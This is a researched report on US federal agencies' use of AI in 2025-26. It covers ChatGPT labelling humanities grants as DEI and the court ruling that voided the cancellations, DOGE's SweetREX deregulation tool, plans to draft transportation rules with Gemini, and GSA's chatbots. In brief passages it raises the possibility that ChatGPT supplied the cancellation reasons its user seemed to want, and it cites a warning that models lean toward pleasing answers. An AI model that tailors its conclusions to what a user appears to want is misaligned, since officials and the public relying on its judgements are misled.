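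On the day of the meeting, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a list of 1,295 grants from Joe Biden's presidency. About $322 million of the grant money had not yet been paid out, and Cavanaugh wrote that it "can presumably be clawed back". McDonald understood the aim to be a "clean slate".

### What Fox asked ChatGPT

Wolfson sent the staff's ratings to DOGE the next day. According to the American Council of Learned Societies, one of the organizations that sued, Fox marked as DEI every grant the staff had flagged, whether its rating was low or high (ACLS, 2026). For grants the staff had rated "not applicable", Fox used ChatGPT to look for a connection to DEI that they had not found. He testified that he was looking for more grants to put "on the road to termination".

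He asked ChatGPT, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" It had to begin with yes or no and add a brief explanation, all in fewer than 120 characters, which is less than half the space VA employees had to defend a contract. He also told it not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description", presumably so the answers would read well in a spreadsheet. According to ACLS, he submitted 1,162 grant descriptions this way.

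ChatGPT received only the short description of each project in the endowment's spreadsheet, not the application or the experts' assessments. Fox and Cavanaugh had not read those either. Cavanaugh defended the descriptions as "thorough". Fox did not define DEI in the prompt and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

The words "at all" made it easy to answer yes. McMahon listed projects with no obvious link to DEI that ChatGPT had nevertheless connected to it:

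| Project | ChatGPT's reason |
|---|---|
| Restoring Albany's oldest Dutch colonial building | It celebrates the architecture and culture of the Dutch colonial period |
| Publishing all surviving inscribed laws of classical Rome | It "contributes to understanding Roman history and law" |
| Digitizing Boston Pops broadcasts from 1958 to 1979 | It shares "valuable cultural heritage" |
| A new pavilion at a whaling museum | It creates "an inclusive and impactful experience" |
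| A history of how the plastics industry influenced cities | The industry persuaded officials to favor plastics |

ChatGPT was also inconsistent. It answered yes for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans and no for a similar program for veterans in West Texas.

Other answers matched Fox's own views, and he would probably have reached the same conclusions without ChatGPT. ChatGPT answered yes for a documentary about the Colfax massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction. Fox agreed in his deposition, explaining, "It's focused on a singular race." He gave a similar reason for a film about Jewish women whom the Nazis used as slave labor.

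Fox copied ChatGPT's answers word for word into the spreadsheets that DOGE used to choose which grants to cut, though he called the answers an "intermediary step". The government could not name a grant he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reason.

### How DOGE overruled the acting chairman

McDonald received the spreadsheets without learning how Fox had produced the reasons. He testified that he did not know about ChatGPT and did not think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing grants to terminate. On April 1 he wrote to Fox that where the stated reason showed no DEI component, there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding", but he conceded that "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox had both rejected the recommendation.

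The day before, Fox had written to McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top". He added that he would prefer McDonald to stay on their side, but asked him to say if he was "no longer interested". Cavanaugh later admitted that the White House had not applied any such pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed things up. He also said DOGE worked so quickly to avoid "Government employees dragging their feet on cancellations". DOGE therefore expected officials to resist by delaying, and it responded with deadlines and pressure on their boss.

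Fox sent most of the termination notices on April 2, from an email address outside the endowment's system. The notices ended with "/s/ Michael McDonald". McDonald had agreed to the use of his name, and said DOGE staff had presumably typed it. One version of the letter did not mention DEI or any of ChatGPT's reasons. It said that the endowment was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda and that the recipients' grants did not comply with the grant agreement, although DOGE had not checked whether they complied.

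The endowment's chief information officer, Brett Bobley, had helped compile the staff ratings. He told one group of recipients that DOGE had canceled their award and that staff like him "didn't realize it was happening".

McDonald objected to some of the cancellations but did not resign or withhold his name, so DOGE could overrule him and still send the letters as if he had made the decision. The administration therefore did not need to replace him, whereas at the Treasury it had needed a successor to do what David Lebryk refused to do.

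### Whether ChatGPT affected the outcome

DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years. Because the lists covered about 97% of the grants, ChatGPT's answers could not have made much difference to which ones survived.

DOGE marked 1,057 of the terminated grants as DEI. It canceled several hundred others without that label, and McMahon concluded that it did so because the previous administration had awarded them. DOGE could therefore cancel a grant even if ChatGPT had answered "no" when asked whether it involved DEI. Wolfson testified that Fox and Cavanaugh had made clear they were targeting any grant that "didn't fit the priorities of the new administration", whether or not it involved DEI.

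The grants that survived were mostly for archival projects, such as the papers of George Washington and Albert Einstein. ACLS says McDonald and Wolfson compiled the list to recommend grants to keep. If so, the endowment's leaders had a little more influence than McDonald's defeat on April 1 suggests, although he could not explain in his deposition why DOGE had kept particular grants.

ChatGPT mainly supplied written reasons for cancellations, most of which DOGE wanted anyway. With it, Fox could produce hundreds of explanations in less than three weeks without asking anyone at the endowment to write or defend them. An employee asked to explain why Roman law was DEI might have refused or disagreed.

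The endowment's staff had in effect already given that answer when they rated such grants "not applicable". On these grants, DOGE used ChatGPT's output to contradict staff who knew the field. But DOGE could have overruled them without AI, as it did when it canceled other grants without calling them DEI.

### What the judge decided

The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of the decision. They contained nothing about ChatGPT or how the grants were selected. McMahon ordered another search, and the government produced about 3,700 more documents. In 2025, before seeing these, she had temporarily blocked the cancellations on free speech grounds but had not been persuaded that DOGE lacked authority.

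McMahon ruled for the recipients on May 7, 2026, without a trial, because she found that the undisputed evidence settled the case. Congress had given power over the endowment's grants to its chair, not to DOGE. In another case, the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory". McDonald testified that he "was the final decider", but McMahon called his name on the letters a "fig leaf" and did not believe him, given what he had written to Fox at the time.

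McMahon also found two violations of the Constitution. Government lawyers argued that the government does not have to fund every kind of speech, and that a new administration may set its own priorities. McMahon agreed that a new administration may do this for future grants, within the law. But the endowment funds private scholars to express their own views, and Congress had told it to support work reflecting the country's diversity. She held that officials violated the First Amendment by withdrawing grants because they disliked the recipients' perceived views or associated the grants with Biden.

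The second violation was of the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. McMahon found that Fox's search terms and ChatGPT's reasons had singled out grants by race, ethnicity, religion, sex and other protected traits. The government denied this and said it was rewarding merit and reducing waste, but McMahon found no evidence that DOGE had compared the merit of any projects.

According to McMahon, the government also suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. She compared this to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it", and wrote that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". She held that when officials adopt an AI system's classifications in an official decision, those classifications legally become the government's own. Under this holding, officials cannot avoid responsibility for a decision by saying that they left the judgement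 to a machine, as critics of automated government fear they might.

The vague question and the missing definition are enough to explain most of the strange results. McMahon also suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred from Fox's repeated requests that he wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. That is possible, but nobody tested it, and ChatGPT answered no for some of the descriptions.

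Her ruling counted the DEI ratings by the endowment's own employees as part of the unconstitutional process, since they too had sorted grants by perceived viewpoint. It therefore does not present the employees simply as a check on DOGE. They rated the grants more carefully than ChatGPT did, but they did not refuse the task.

### What the ruling restored

McMahon declared the cancellations void and ordered the government to withdraw the notices and inform every recipient. She also barred it from canceling the same grants again on similar grounds. Her order covers everyone in the class action, about 1,400 recipients. The endowment may still act against a grant on lawful grounds specific to that grant.

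The order does not require the government to pay the money immediately. The Authors Guild (2026), a writers' association that brought one of the two lawsuits, warned that recipients might have to sue for payment in a different court, the Court of Federal Claims. The order also does not bring back the endowment's lost staff or closed programs. McMahon had dismissed the claims about them in 2025.

The day after the ruling, it was unclear whether the government would appeal. *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (Collins, 2026) reported that the White House and the Justice Department had not responded to requests for comment. The endowment has since begun restoring the grants, according to the Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026).

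The decision came too late to save the year some recipients had planned. Katalin Balog, a philosopher at Rutgers University–Newark, said she had to take leave from teaching as a condition of a $60,000 grant for a book on consciousness. DOGE canceled the rest of the grant three months into 2025, and her grant period ended four months before McMahon ruled.

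## AI reviews of federal regulations, 2025 to 2026

To repeal most regulations lawfully, an agency has to propose the repeal in public, explain it and answer the main objections, whereas DOGE could end a humanities grant with an email. Career lawyers and program staff usually do most of the work of a repeal. In 2025 DOGE built an AI tool to do much of it for them, aiming to remove half of all federal regulations by January 20, 2026, the first anniversary of Trump's second inauguration. Staff at the housing department reviewed regulations with the tool, but it is unclear whether any repeal resulted.

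### How the tool worked

The Washington Post used a leaked presentation to reveal the "DOGE AI Deregulation Decision Tool" in July 2025, according to The Guardian's *Doge reportedly using AI tool to create ‘delete list’ of federal regulations* (2025). DOGE's case study was the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). HUD later released instructions and slides that explain the tool in much more detail to Democracy Forward, a legal group critical of the administration (HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026)). SweetREX is named after its creator, Christopher Sweet. *FAR from the APA* (Goodwin and Salem, 2026) describes him as a third-year economics undergraduate and reports that the tool runs mainly on Google's Gemini model.

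The tool reviews regulations one section at a time. A section is a numbered unit of the federal rulebook and may be a sentence or several pages long. For each section, the tool collects the statutes that the regulation cites as its legal authority and sends them to a language model with a prompt of more than 8,000 words. The model determines whether the statutes require the section and recommends keeping it, deleting it or deleting part of it. Its answers go into a spreadsheet with one row per section.

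Program staff then mark where they agree or disagree. The software turns the completed spreadsheet into a marked-up copy of the regulation and a draft of the legal notice announcing the repeal. Lawyers edit the draft and send it to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of the White House budget office that reviews significant regulations. DOGE planned to add two more functions in August and September 2025, one to group public comments that make similar arguments and one to draft the final rule.

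DOGE gave the model nine criteria for finding regulations to remove. Four concern legality, such as whether a regulation has a clear basis in "the best reading" of its statute. Three concern burdens on businesses and the economy, one covers regulations that merely repeat a statute, and one covers regulations that classify people by race. HUD released these criteria but withheld other slides about the prompt. One withheld slide is titled "Establishing a High Threshold for Compliance", which suggests that DOGE made it hard for a regulation to pass.

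A regulation can be lawful even if no statute requires it, because Congress often lets an agency decide which rules to write. The tool's main test therefore identifies rules an agency may be free to drop. Whether the agency should drop them is a policy question, and DOGE also asked the model to judge that through the three economic criteria. HUD's list of the model's inputs includes only statutes, with no cost figures or information about how the housing programs work. A model working only from the cited statutes could also miss a duty imposed by a court order or another law.

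### What DOGE claimed in July 2025

The presentation, dated July 1, contained several large numbers that describe very different things.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| 200,000 regulations to review | Planned scope |
| 100,000 regulations to remove | Target for January 2026 |
| 93% less labor | DOGE's own estimate |
| 1,083 sections decided at HUD in under two weeks | HUD staff confirmed a review of roughly this size, but not the decisions |
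| "100% of deregulations" written at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | DOGE's claim, with no number of rules attached |

Agencies had until September 1 to finish their own lists, which DOGE would then combine into "a delete list of 50% of all Federal Regulations", according to Thubron in *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*. So DOGE had settled on the total of 100,000 before agencies had decided which regulations they could do without, though news reports sometimes presented that number as the result of the AI's analysis.

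DOGE's savings estimate seems to be based on the same 50%. DOGE put the cost of complying with federal regulations at $3.1 trillion a year and the savings from removing half of them at $1.5 trillion. This assumes that the deleted half costs about as much as the remaining half, although regulations that no statute requires might cost much less or much more than the rest. The estimate also leaves out any benefits of the deleted regulations.

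The labor estimate rests on round numbers, although it looks more precise. HUD's slides list 10 hours for drafting the first documents, 10 for analyzing more than 100,000 public comments and 10 for drafting the final rule. With AI, the times are 30, 12 and 30 minutes, respectively. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* says the comment review alone takes 36 hours without AI and 2.4 hours with it. Those figures are more likely the totals for all the steps, since they match the 93% saving.

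Someone would have to read nearly three comments a second to get through 100,000 in 10 hours. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that DOGE's assumptions were "wildly incorrect" and that reviewing comments often took weeks, even for rules the department wanted quickly. If the work takes weeks, AI might save more time than DOGE thought. But the slide suggests that DOGE had not measured how long people take to do the work, and it includes no evidence that a 12-minute AI review would be good enough.

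Some reports treated reviewed sections as repealed rules. The Daily Beast's *DOGE Goons Use AI to Delete Hundreds of Federal Regulations* stated that DOGE had "deleted more than a thousand federal regulations". In the presentation, DOGE claimed only "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections", and a decision could be to keep a section. A decision to delete one would only have started the legal process. Three HUD employees told the Post that AI had recently reviewed hundreds of "lines of regulations", and perhaps more than 1,000. They may have meant rows of the spreadsheet, which would fit DOGE's figure well.

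The claim that the consumer finance bureau used the tool to draft all of its repeals is harder to check, because it doesn't include the number of repeals. It also covers only the drafting, so it doesn't show that any repeal took effect.

Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026) reported that officials planned to have the software "even write new federal statutes". But HUD's slides describe drafting regulations, which agencies write, rather than statutes, which Congress enacts.

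### How much control HUD's staff had

HUD told the Post that it did not intend the tool "to replace the judgement, discretion and expertise of staff". DOGE likewise promised program staff in its slides that they were "in full control of which regulations stay or go". In principle, this was a strong form of human oversight, because staff could reject any recommendation and the software would redraft accordingly.

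The instructions made it easier to accept a deletion than to prevent one. DOGE told staff that "the proposed regulatory eliminations are the default case". Staff who agreed with a deletion only had to select "agree", while those who wanted to keep a section the tool had marked for deletion had to explain in three or four sentences why it was essential. Deleting a section the tool had recommended keeping required only one sentence. DOGE staff would then go over the suggested changes with the program staff and, "at times", with lawyers if any were available.

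Writing three or four sentences on each of 1,083 sections is a lot of work, especially for a department that lost almost a third of its staff in 2025. DOGE's pace at HUD works out to more than 100 sections per working day.

DOGE had a reason to put the burden on people who wanted to keep regulations. Trump had given agencies 60 days to list regulations for removal, and according to the slides, many departments missed the deadline. In the administration's view, staff had already had their chance to review the rules without AI. A new government may also lawfully prefer fewer regulations, and someone has to decide what happens to those nobody defends.

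HUD employees found mistakes in the tool's legal analysis. One told the Post that in a couple of places the tool had marked a regulation as going beyond the statute, but "the AI read the language wrong". These errors matter because they were in the tool's main task. Human reviewers caught them, but the employee's account does not show how many others they missed.

Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, argues that agencies should not use a model's answer if checking it takes as much effort as doing the analysis from scratch. A lawyer can easily check a model's description of one court case, but it is much harder to confirm that a rule is consistent with every relevant case. SweetREX's most important answer, that no statute requires a section, is also hard to check, because the reviewer has to search the statutes for something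 the model may have overlooked. When the model finds that a statute does require a section, it can cite the clause for the reviewer to read.

Ascher also warns that models tend to produce the answer their users seem to want, and recommends showing reviewers the prompt. An anonymous source who knew the HUD documents similarly told FedScoop that DOGE's instructions would push the model toward repeal. This is plausible, but testing it would require running the same sections through both DOGE's prompt and a neutral one, and the full text of DOGE's prompt is not public.

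### The legal steps for repealing a regulation

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency normally repeals a regulation by the same process it used to create it. It publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking that describes the change and its legal authority, and anyone may then comment. The agency must consider the comments, respond to the significant ones and publish a final rule with its reasons. OIRA reviews the more important rules before the agency proposes them and again before they become final.

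People affected by a regulation's repeal can sue. A court will set the repeal aside if it is "arbitrary and capricious", which in practice means that the agency ignored an important part of the problem, contradicted its own evidence or relied on factors Congress did not want it to consider. In 1983 the Supreme Court applied this test against the Reagan administration, which had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars without adequately explaining why.

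Courts also expect an agency to be willing to change its mind. *AI for Federal Rulemaking* quotes a leading case that forbids an agency to start with an "unalterably closed mind". It also notes that agencies must analyze a rule's costs and benefits and its effects on small businesses. Opponents of a HUD repeal could cite the "default case" instruction as evidence of a closed mind. The instruction probably wouldn't be enough alone, since every new administration arrives with preferences and HUD's staff could reverse the default. DOGE's preset 50% target might be stronger evidence if an agency had refused to reconsider a deletion in order to meet it.

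These requirements give career lawyers several chances to object. At HUD, the lead lawyer for each program was supposed to sign off on every section. But the software did not read the sign-off column of the spreadsheet, so it could draft a repeal that no lawyer had approved. Lawyers had a more effective check afterwards, when they had to edit the draft and submit it to OIRA. They could rewrite it, flag a conflict with an earlier reviewer or refuse to submit it.

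Lawyers could also influence how quickly a repeal took effect. The software produced two versions of each notice, one for the normal process and one for a "direct final rule", which takes effect without a separate proposal unless someone raises a serious objection. DOGE's instructions reserved the direct version for routine changes unlikely to draw opposition. Program staff recommended which version to use, but a lawyer who thought a repeal was controversial had good grounds to insist on the normal process.

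An appointee could overrule such a lawyer or give the work to a more willing one, as Bove did in the Adams case. But the legal reasons would still be missing. Companies, tenants' groups and former officials could raise the same objection in public comments, and the agency would have to answer it. Outsiders had no comparable chance to object to a grant termination before it took effect.

The administration has sometimes avoided these steps without using AI. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process* (2025) found that agencies were repeatedly skipping notice and comment. One such rule ended the Agriculture Department's consideration of race and sex in awarding loans and grants. In another case, Trump signed an order to loosen limits on water flow in showerheads and declared that no comment period was necessary. The law allows exceptions, such as for emergencies,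 and courts decide whether they apply. When an agency skips the comment period and the rule stands, career staff and the public both lose an opportunity to object, whether or not AI drafted the rule.

### Drafting transportation rules with Gemini

The Department of Transportation planned to use AI to write new rules as well as to repeal old ones. ProPublica reported this in January 2026 from department records and interviews with six employees. The previous month, more than 100 staff, including division heads and senior lawyers, had attended a demonstration of the department's version of Gemini. Attendees recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. He also described most of the explanatory part of a rule as "word salad".

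The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, set out the plan at a meeting in January. According to the notes, he wanted rules to go from an idea to a draft ready for OIRA in 30 days, and said getting the draft from Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. "We don't need the perfect rule on XYZ," he said. "We want good enough." Writing a complex rule can otherwise take months or years. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals, and several employees were alarmed by the plan.

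At the demonstration, the presenter gave Gemini a topic that an audience member had suggested. Gemini produced a document that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, but one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text of the regulation, the only part that would have become law. The presenter dismissed the explanation that accompanies a regulation as word salad, but courts read it to decide whether the agency had good reasons.

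One employee thought the presenter expected their jobs to become proofreading "this machine product." People would still be involved, but their work would change. An official who writes a rule has to look for the evidence and the legal authority, and may discover that one of them is missing, which is easy to overlook when correcting a fluent draft. Ascher quotes the law professor Bridget Dooling's warning that when people skip the writing, "it's easy to skip the thinking." Dooling also told ProPublica that trying the tools would make sense if agencies did so with a lot of skepticism.

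In Zerzan's plan, people would still choose the subject, edit the draft and send it to OIRA. Tech Policy Press goes further than the evidence when it argues that the department would let models "do the deciding" rather than just assist staff. Part of its argument rests on a prediction about humans monitoring "AI-to-AI interactions", which a cybersecurity manager at one of the department's agencies made at a separate event.

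The plan's scale is also uncertain. One employee said the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule that was not yet published. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear" for the whole government, but four senior technology officials in the administration knew of no wider plan, and one of them dismissed the claim as "very much a marketing thing".

The Transportation Department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump's return, including more than 100 lawyers. ProPublica's report doesn't show that the department let them go because of Gemini. Mike Horton, the department's former acting AI chief, said the plan did not exist when he left in August 2025. The more likely risk is that the remaining lawyers will have more drafts to check and less time for each. Ascher suggests limiting AI use to what staff can properly review, which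 would rule out much of the speed Zerzan wanted.

### What had happened by late 2026

There is no reliable figure for how many regulations agencies have repealed with SweetREX's help. FedScoop's source said that neither the HUD documents nor the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, shows whether the department repealed or wrote any rule based on the tool's recommendations. HUD did not answer FedScoop's questions about whether it had deployed the tool, and left it out of its inventory of AI uses. Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes unrestricted use of AI in rulemaking, also said it was unclear whether DOGE had used SweetREX over the past year.

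The White House never publicly adopted the 100,000 target. When the Post asked about the plan in July 2025, spokesperson Harrison Fields said "no single plan has been approved or green-lit". DOGE's timetable was very tight even if the tool worked as DOGE described. Agencies would propose the repeals in September and OIRA would approve them in October, with comment periods and final rules in November and December, according to Fox Business' *DOGE develops innovative AI tool to eliminate unnecessary federal regulations*.

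DOGE almost certainly missed the target by a wide margin. *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* (Revell, 2026) reported that the administration published a plan for 702 deregulatory actions in July 2026, almost six months after the deadline. One action can remove many sections, but these would have to remove about 140 each on average to reach 100,000, and the administration had yet to carry them out. It expected them to save $1.5 trillion, the amount DOGE had promised to save every year by deleting half of all regulations. The plan is ambitious by ordinary standards, and nothing in it shows that AI chose the actions.

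Other agencies have used AI for parts of the same work. Ascher notes that the Treasury reported a tool that can identify regulations to rescind and draft the documents. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to analyze public comments. The clearest confirmation that an agency has used AI in repeals comes from the VA. Its records show that it used AI in repealing guidance documents, according to Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions*. Guidance explains how an agency interprets the law or intends to apply it. Agencies can usually withdraw guidance without notice and comment, so a career official who objects has fewer formal steps to rely on.

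In August 2026, former federal officials were still saying there was a risk that courts would overturn AI-assisted rules. Jones and Ünel observe in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?* that the Act may not ban agencies from relying on AI altogether. Goodwin and Salem warn more specifically that a commercial model might give weight to something Congress did not want an agency to consider, such as a stereotype in the model's training data, and that the agency would have no way of knowing.

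Judges can't know what an official was thinking either, so they usually judge the agency's process and stated reasons. A repeal with sound reasons might survive even if a model wrote the first draft. An agency that merely accepted the model's reasons would be in a weaker position, and after the humanities grants ruling it could not expect blaming the software to work.

Democracy Forward has also sued HUD and the State Department for records of how they used AI for several purposes, including rewriting or repealing regulations. It describes the case in *Administration is Violating Public’s Right to Know How AI is Being Used*. The records could show which repeals an AI model first recommended and whether anyone at HUD disagreed, though the suit does not ask a court to restore any regulation.

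## The General Services Administration's chatbot, from GSAi to USAi

In March 2025, GSA gave its entire staff a general chatbot and let them decide what to ask it, whereas in the AI reviews of contracts, grants and regulations, a few DOGE employees chose the task and controlled the prompt. GSA's usage records make it unlikely that the chatbot replaced the agency's technologists, at least in 2025. Some news outlets described it as their replacement because GSA was dismissing many of them at the time.

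### A chatbot older than DOGE

The project began under the Biden administration. Skinner (2025), in *On GSAi*, writes that he worked on it from November 2023 to January 2024, when it was called the "AI sandbox". It let federal software developers try AI tools safely and find out whether they were useful. DOGE later fired Skinner, who says that nobody from the new administration wrote any of the code. BGR's *DOGE Might Replace Some Government Workers With AI* dates the start to 2024, also before Trump's return.

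About 150 GSA employees tried the chatbot, by then named GSAi, in a February 2025 pilot, and around 1,500 had access by early March, according to *Elon Musk's DOGE is reportedly automating government tasks with an AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025). The article summarizes reporting by Wired, whose sources said that DOGE had greatly accelerated the release. GSA opened the tool to all its staff on March 20.

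Users could choose from two versions of Anthropic's Claude and one Meta Llama model. An internal memo suggested using them to draft emails, create talking points, summarize text and write code. It also told staff not to enter nonpublic information, including work products, internal emails and personal details. Employees were therefore not supposed to paste in a supplier's confidential bid and ask whether to accept it.

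An agency official told FedScoop that the models had no access to GSA's internal knowledge bases either (*GSA debuts new generative AI tool for workers*). One employee told Wired that the chatbot was "about as good as an intern" and gave "generic and guessable answers". The restrictions help explain this, because a model with no access to an agency's documents can produce little that is specific to the agency.

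The official told FedScoop that the main aim was to get staff used to AI. GSA was measuring how many people adopted the chatbot, not how many hours or workers it saved, and did not intend it for official decisions. DOGE reportedly hoped eventually to use it to analyze contracts and procurement data. That spring, GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, was testing how well different models answered procurement questions. He told MeriTalk that he didn't want to give staff "a tool that's just giving random advice".

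### What GSA found when it studied its own staff

In *Learning about GSA employees' GenAI usage and support needs*, GSA evaluated the chatbot, which it now called GSA chat. It analyzed usage logs from the tool's first five weeks, March 21 to April 25, 2025, and ran an online survey from May 5 to June 2. The survey was open to all employees, and 281 answered it. GSA then interviewed six of the respondents.

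According to the logs, 3,959 employees, about 35% of the staff, had used GSA chat at least once. The median user entered six prompts in the five weeks, and only about 2% of the staff, or roughly 230 people, used it every day.

| How often people used GSA chat | Share of GSA staff | Share of survey respondents | Barrier they chose most often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | about 65% | 26% | AI not useful for their work, or they preferred another AI tool |
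| At least once | 24% | 38% | Quality of the output |
| Weekly | 9% | 22% | Missing features and inaccurate content |
| At least daily | 2% | 14% | Missing features |

Survey respondents who used the chatbot did so mostly to draft or edit text, summarize documents and do research. The benefit they cited most often was saving time. The most common complaint, from 52% of respondents, was that the chatbot was not part of the software they already worked in. A third chose inaccurate content as a barrier to using it more, and a third chose poor output quality. Among the 33 respondents who had avoided every generative AI tool, the most common worry was that people would rely on AI too much and think less critically.

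The log figures are more reliable than the survey figures because they cover everyone who used the tool. The survey reached only about 2% of GSA's employees, and frequent users were more likely to answer it. Its percentages therefore describe unusually keen users, though even they had many complaints. The evaluation also had no analysis plan, so the evaluators had not committed in advance to particular comparisons. They did not measure time saved or compare the quality of work done with and without the chatbot.

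Usage may have grown after the first five weeks. The logs also exclude some AI use, since employees could use ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. But the typical user sent six prompts in five weeks, far too few to cover a departed colleague's job.

GSA's calculation of the 35% also shows how quickly the agency was shrinking. It had 13,113 employees at the end of April, but the evaluators left out 1,661 of them, about one in eight, because they had already accepted the deferred resignation offer.

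### The closing of 18F

GSA eliminated 18F, its best-known technology team, before most staff received the chatbot. 18F's software specialists helped other agencies build and buy technology. At about 1 a.m. on Saturday, March 1, 2025, Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla engineer who ran GSA's technology service, emailed staff that GSA had classed 18F as "non-critical" and was eliminating it.

Nextgov/FCW's *GSA eliminates 18F* (2025) reported that the closure affected around 90 people, while Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Shutters Obama-Era Technology Office 18F* (2025) reported about 85 dismissal notices. Reports of about 90 technology layoffs at GSA that spring most likely refer to this closure rather than a separate round. The agency was making deeper cuts elsewhere. Employees told NPR that it had dismissed more than 1,000 people in February and aimed to cut its public buildings division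 by 63%. Biometric Update reported that Shedd also warned that the rest of the technology service would shrink by half, and that more layoff notices followed.

Some journalists connected these losses to the chatbot. Gizmodo wrote that GSA was getting it "to make up for all that lost labor". Nolan suggested more cautiously that DOGE might justify the firings by using the chatbot to make the remaining employees more productive. They had some reason to suspect this. 18F's work had included writing software, and 404 Media reported that Shedd had proposed "AI coding agents" to write software across the government at a staff meeting in February, along with a central database of contracts to analyze.

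The timing, however, suggests that GSA's leaders did not need the chatbot to close 18F. Musk posted that the office was "deleted" about a month before the layoffs, according to Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office* (2025). When he posted, at most a small pilot group had access to the chatbot. GSA told MeriTalk that it had acted to support the president's recent orders, including the February order for large layoffs. In May 2025, 80 former 18F employees appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, arguing that Musk and DOGE had "unlawfully targeted" them and that the administration had not followed the layoff rules, according to Heckman's *GSA shutting down 18F was 'retaliation' by DOGE, former staff claim* (2025).

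The chatbot could not have done the office's work. Former employees told FedScoop that the closure left several projects in doubt, including one on passport processing. A language model could have written parts of the code for such a project, but GSA chat had no access to internal records and could not interview passport staff to find out where applications were getting stuck.

On the day of the full release, GSA's acting head, Stephen Ehikian, demonstrated the chatbot on stage by asking it to "write me a website". According to Skinner, the resulting site displayed "Welcome to Our Company" and did not meet the legal requirements for a federal site. Skinner had just lost his job to DOGE and is scathing about its staff, so he is not a neutral witness. He nevertheless rejects the theory that AI was going to replace the people DOGE had fired. He believed that DOGE's leaders "don't want to replace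 us at all" and just wanted the work to end.

Skinner also suspected that the firings and the AI were both meant to remove people from the evaluation of contracts. He gives no direct evidence of such a plan at GSA, but a DOGE engineer at the VA was writing his contract script in the same week.

GSA did lose people who might have objected to careless uses of AI. A colleague of Skinner's had warned in an earlier demonstration of the sandbox that you could "get yourself into trouble thinking that it can do things that it can't". Agencies could ask 18F for this kind of advice before they bought or built a system, until it closed just as the government was buying far more AI.

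### How USAi differs from the first chatbot

In August 2025 GSA turned its internal tool into USAi, a platform that any federal agency could use for free. It began as a six-month trial, and each agency that joined signed a memorandum with GSA and received its own copy. At launch the platform offered models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and GSA later added models from Amazon, Microsoft and Musk's xAI. Staff could send the same prompt to several models and compare the answers.

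GSA decided which models to admit. One official called the agency a "curator of sorts" in FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies*. GSA tested each model first for unsafe output such as hate speech, then for how well it answered questions, and finally for how well it resisted testers' attempts to make it misbehave. Agencies could see the scores, including those for bias.

Besides the chatbot, USAi includes a management console and an API. The console lets an agency's managers control who can use which model and see usage, costs and the topics that come up. The API lets an agency's own software send requests to the models without anyone typing them. FedTech's *Tech Trends 2026* (2025) describes it as a tool for automated work such as processing large amounts of data, "rather than human-in-the-loop prompting". An agency that wanted AI to take over an official's caseload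 would use the API, so the change might not appear at all in GSA's figures on how often people opened a chat window.

The limits on what people can enter have loosened too. GSA now advertises on its *Chat* page that staff can safely enter government information, although classified material is still forbidden and each agency sets its own policy on sensitive data. The models are also far more capable than the "intern" of March 2025. By late 2026, GSA's *API Documentation* listed Claude Opus 5 and GPT 6 Astra among the choices.

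It is much less clear how much agencies use USAi. Whitman told FedTech in December 2025 that GSA had rolled it out to more than 20 agencies and that it was "too early to tell" what difference it was making. Four months later, Nextgov/FCW's *GSA to require agencies to pay for USAi* (2026) cited GSA's budget request as showing that 15 agencies were using it and others were on a waiting list. The higher number may include agencies that had access but rarely used it, or some agencies may have left after the trial. In February 2026 Whitman said "we owe the public some transparency" about whether USAi was working, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA aims to publish results on USAi program, official says* (2026). GSA does not seem to have published anything about other agencies as detailed as the study of its own staff.

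GSA began charging agencies for USAi in September 2026. They now pay a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs", according to FedScoop's *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*. A GSA spokesperson had said in April that fees would let the platform grow without relying only on money from Congress. Ryan Palmer, who leads GSA's technical design for AI, argued in October that agencies would still save months because GSA does the "boring work" of buying and testing models for them (Bracken, 2026, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?*). Agencies can also buy AI directly from the companies, and Whitman has said he expects the market to eventually make USAi less relevant.

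### Central control of models, instructions and records

USAi has not replaced workers on the scale that Schneier and Sanders feared, but it gives the General Services Administration some control over the tools that other agencies use.

On February 27, 2026, Trump directed all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over what the military could do with it. GSA, which chooses the models available on USAi, announced the same day that it was removing the company from the platform. Its administrator, Edward Forst, said that GSA "stands with the President". After a federal court suspended the directive on March 26, GSA withdrew its announcement and restored Anthropic's models.

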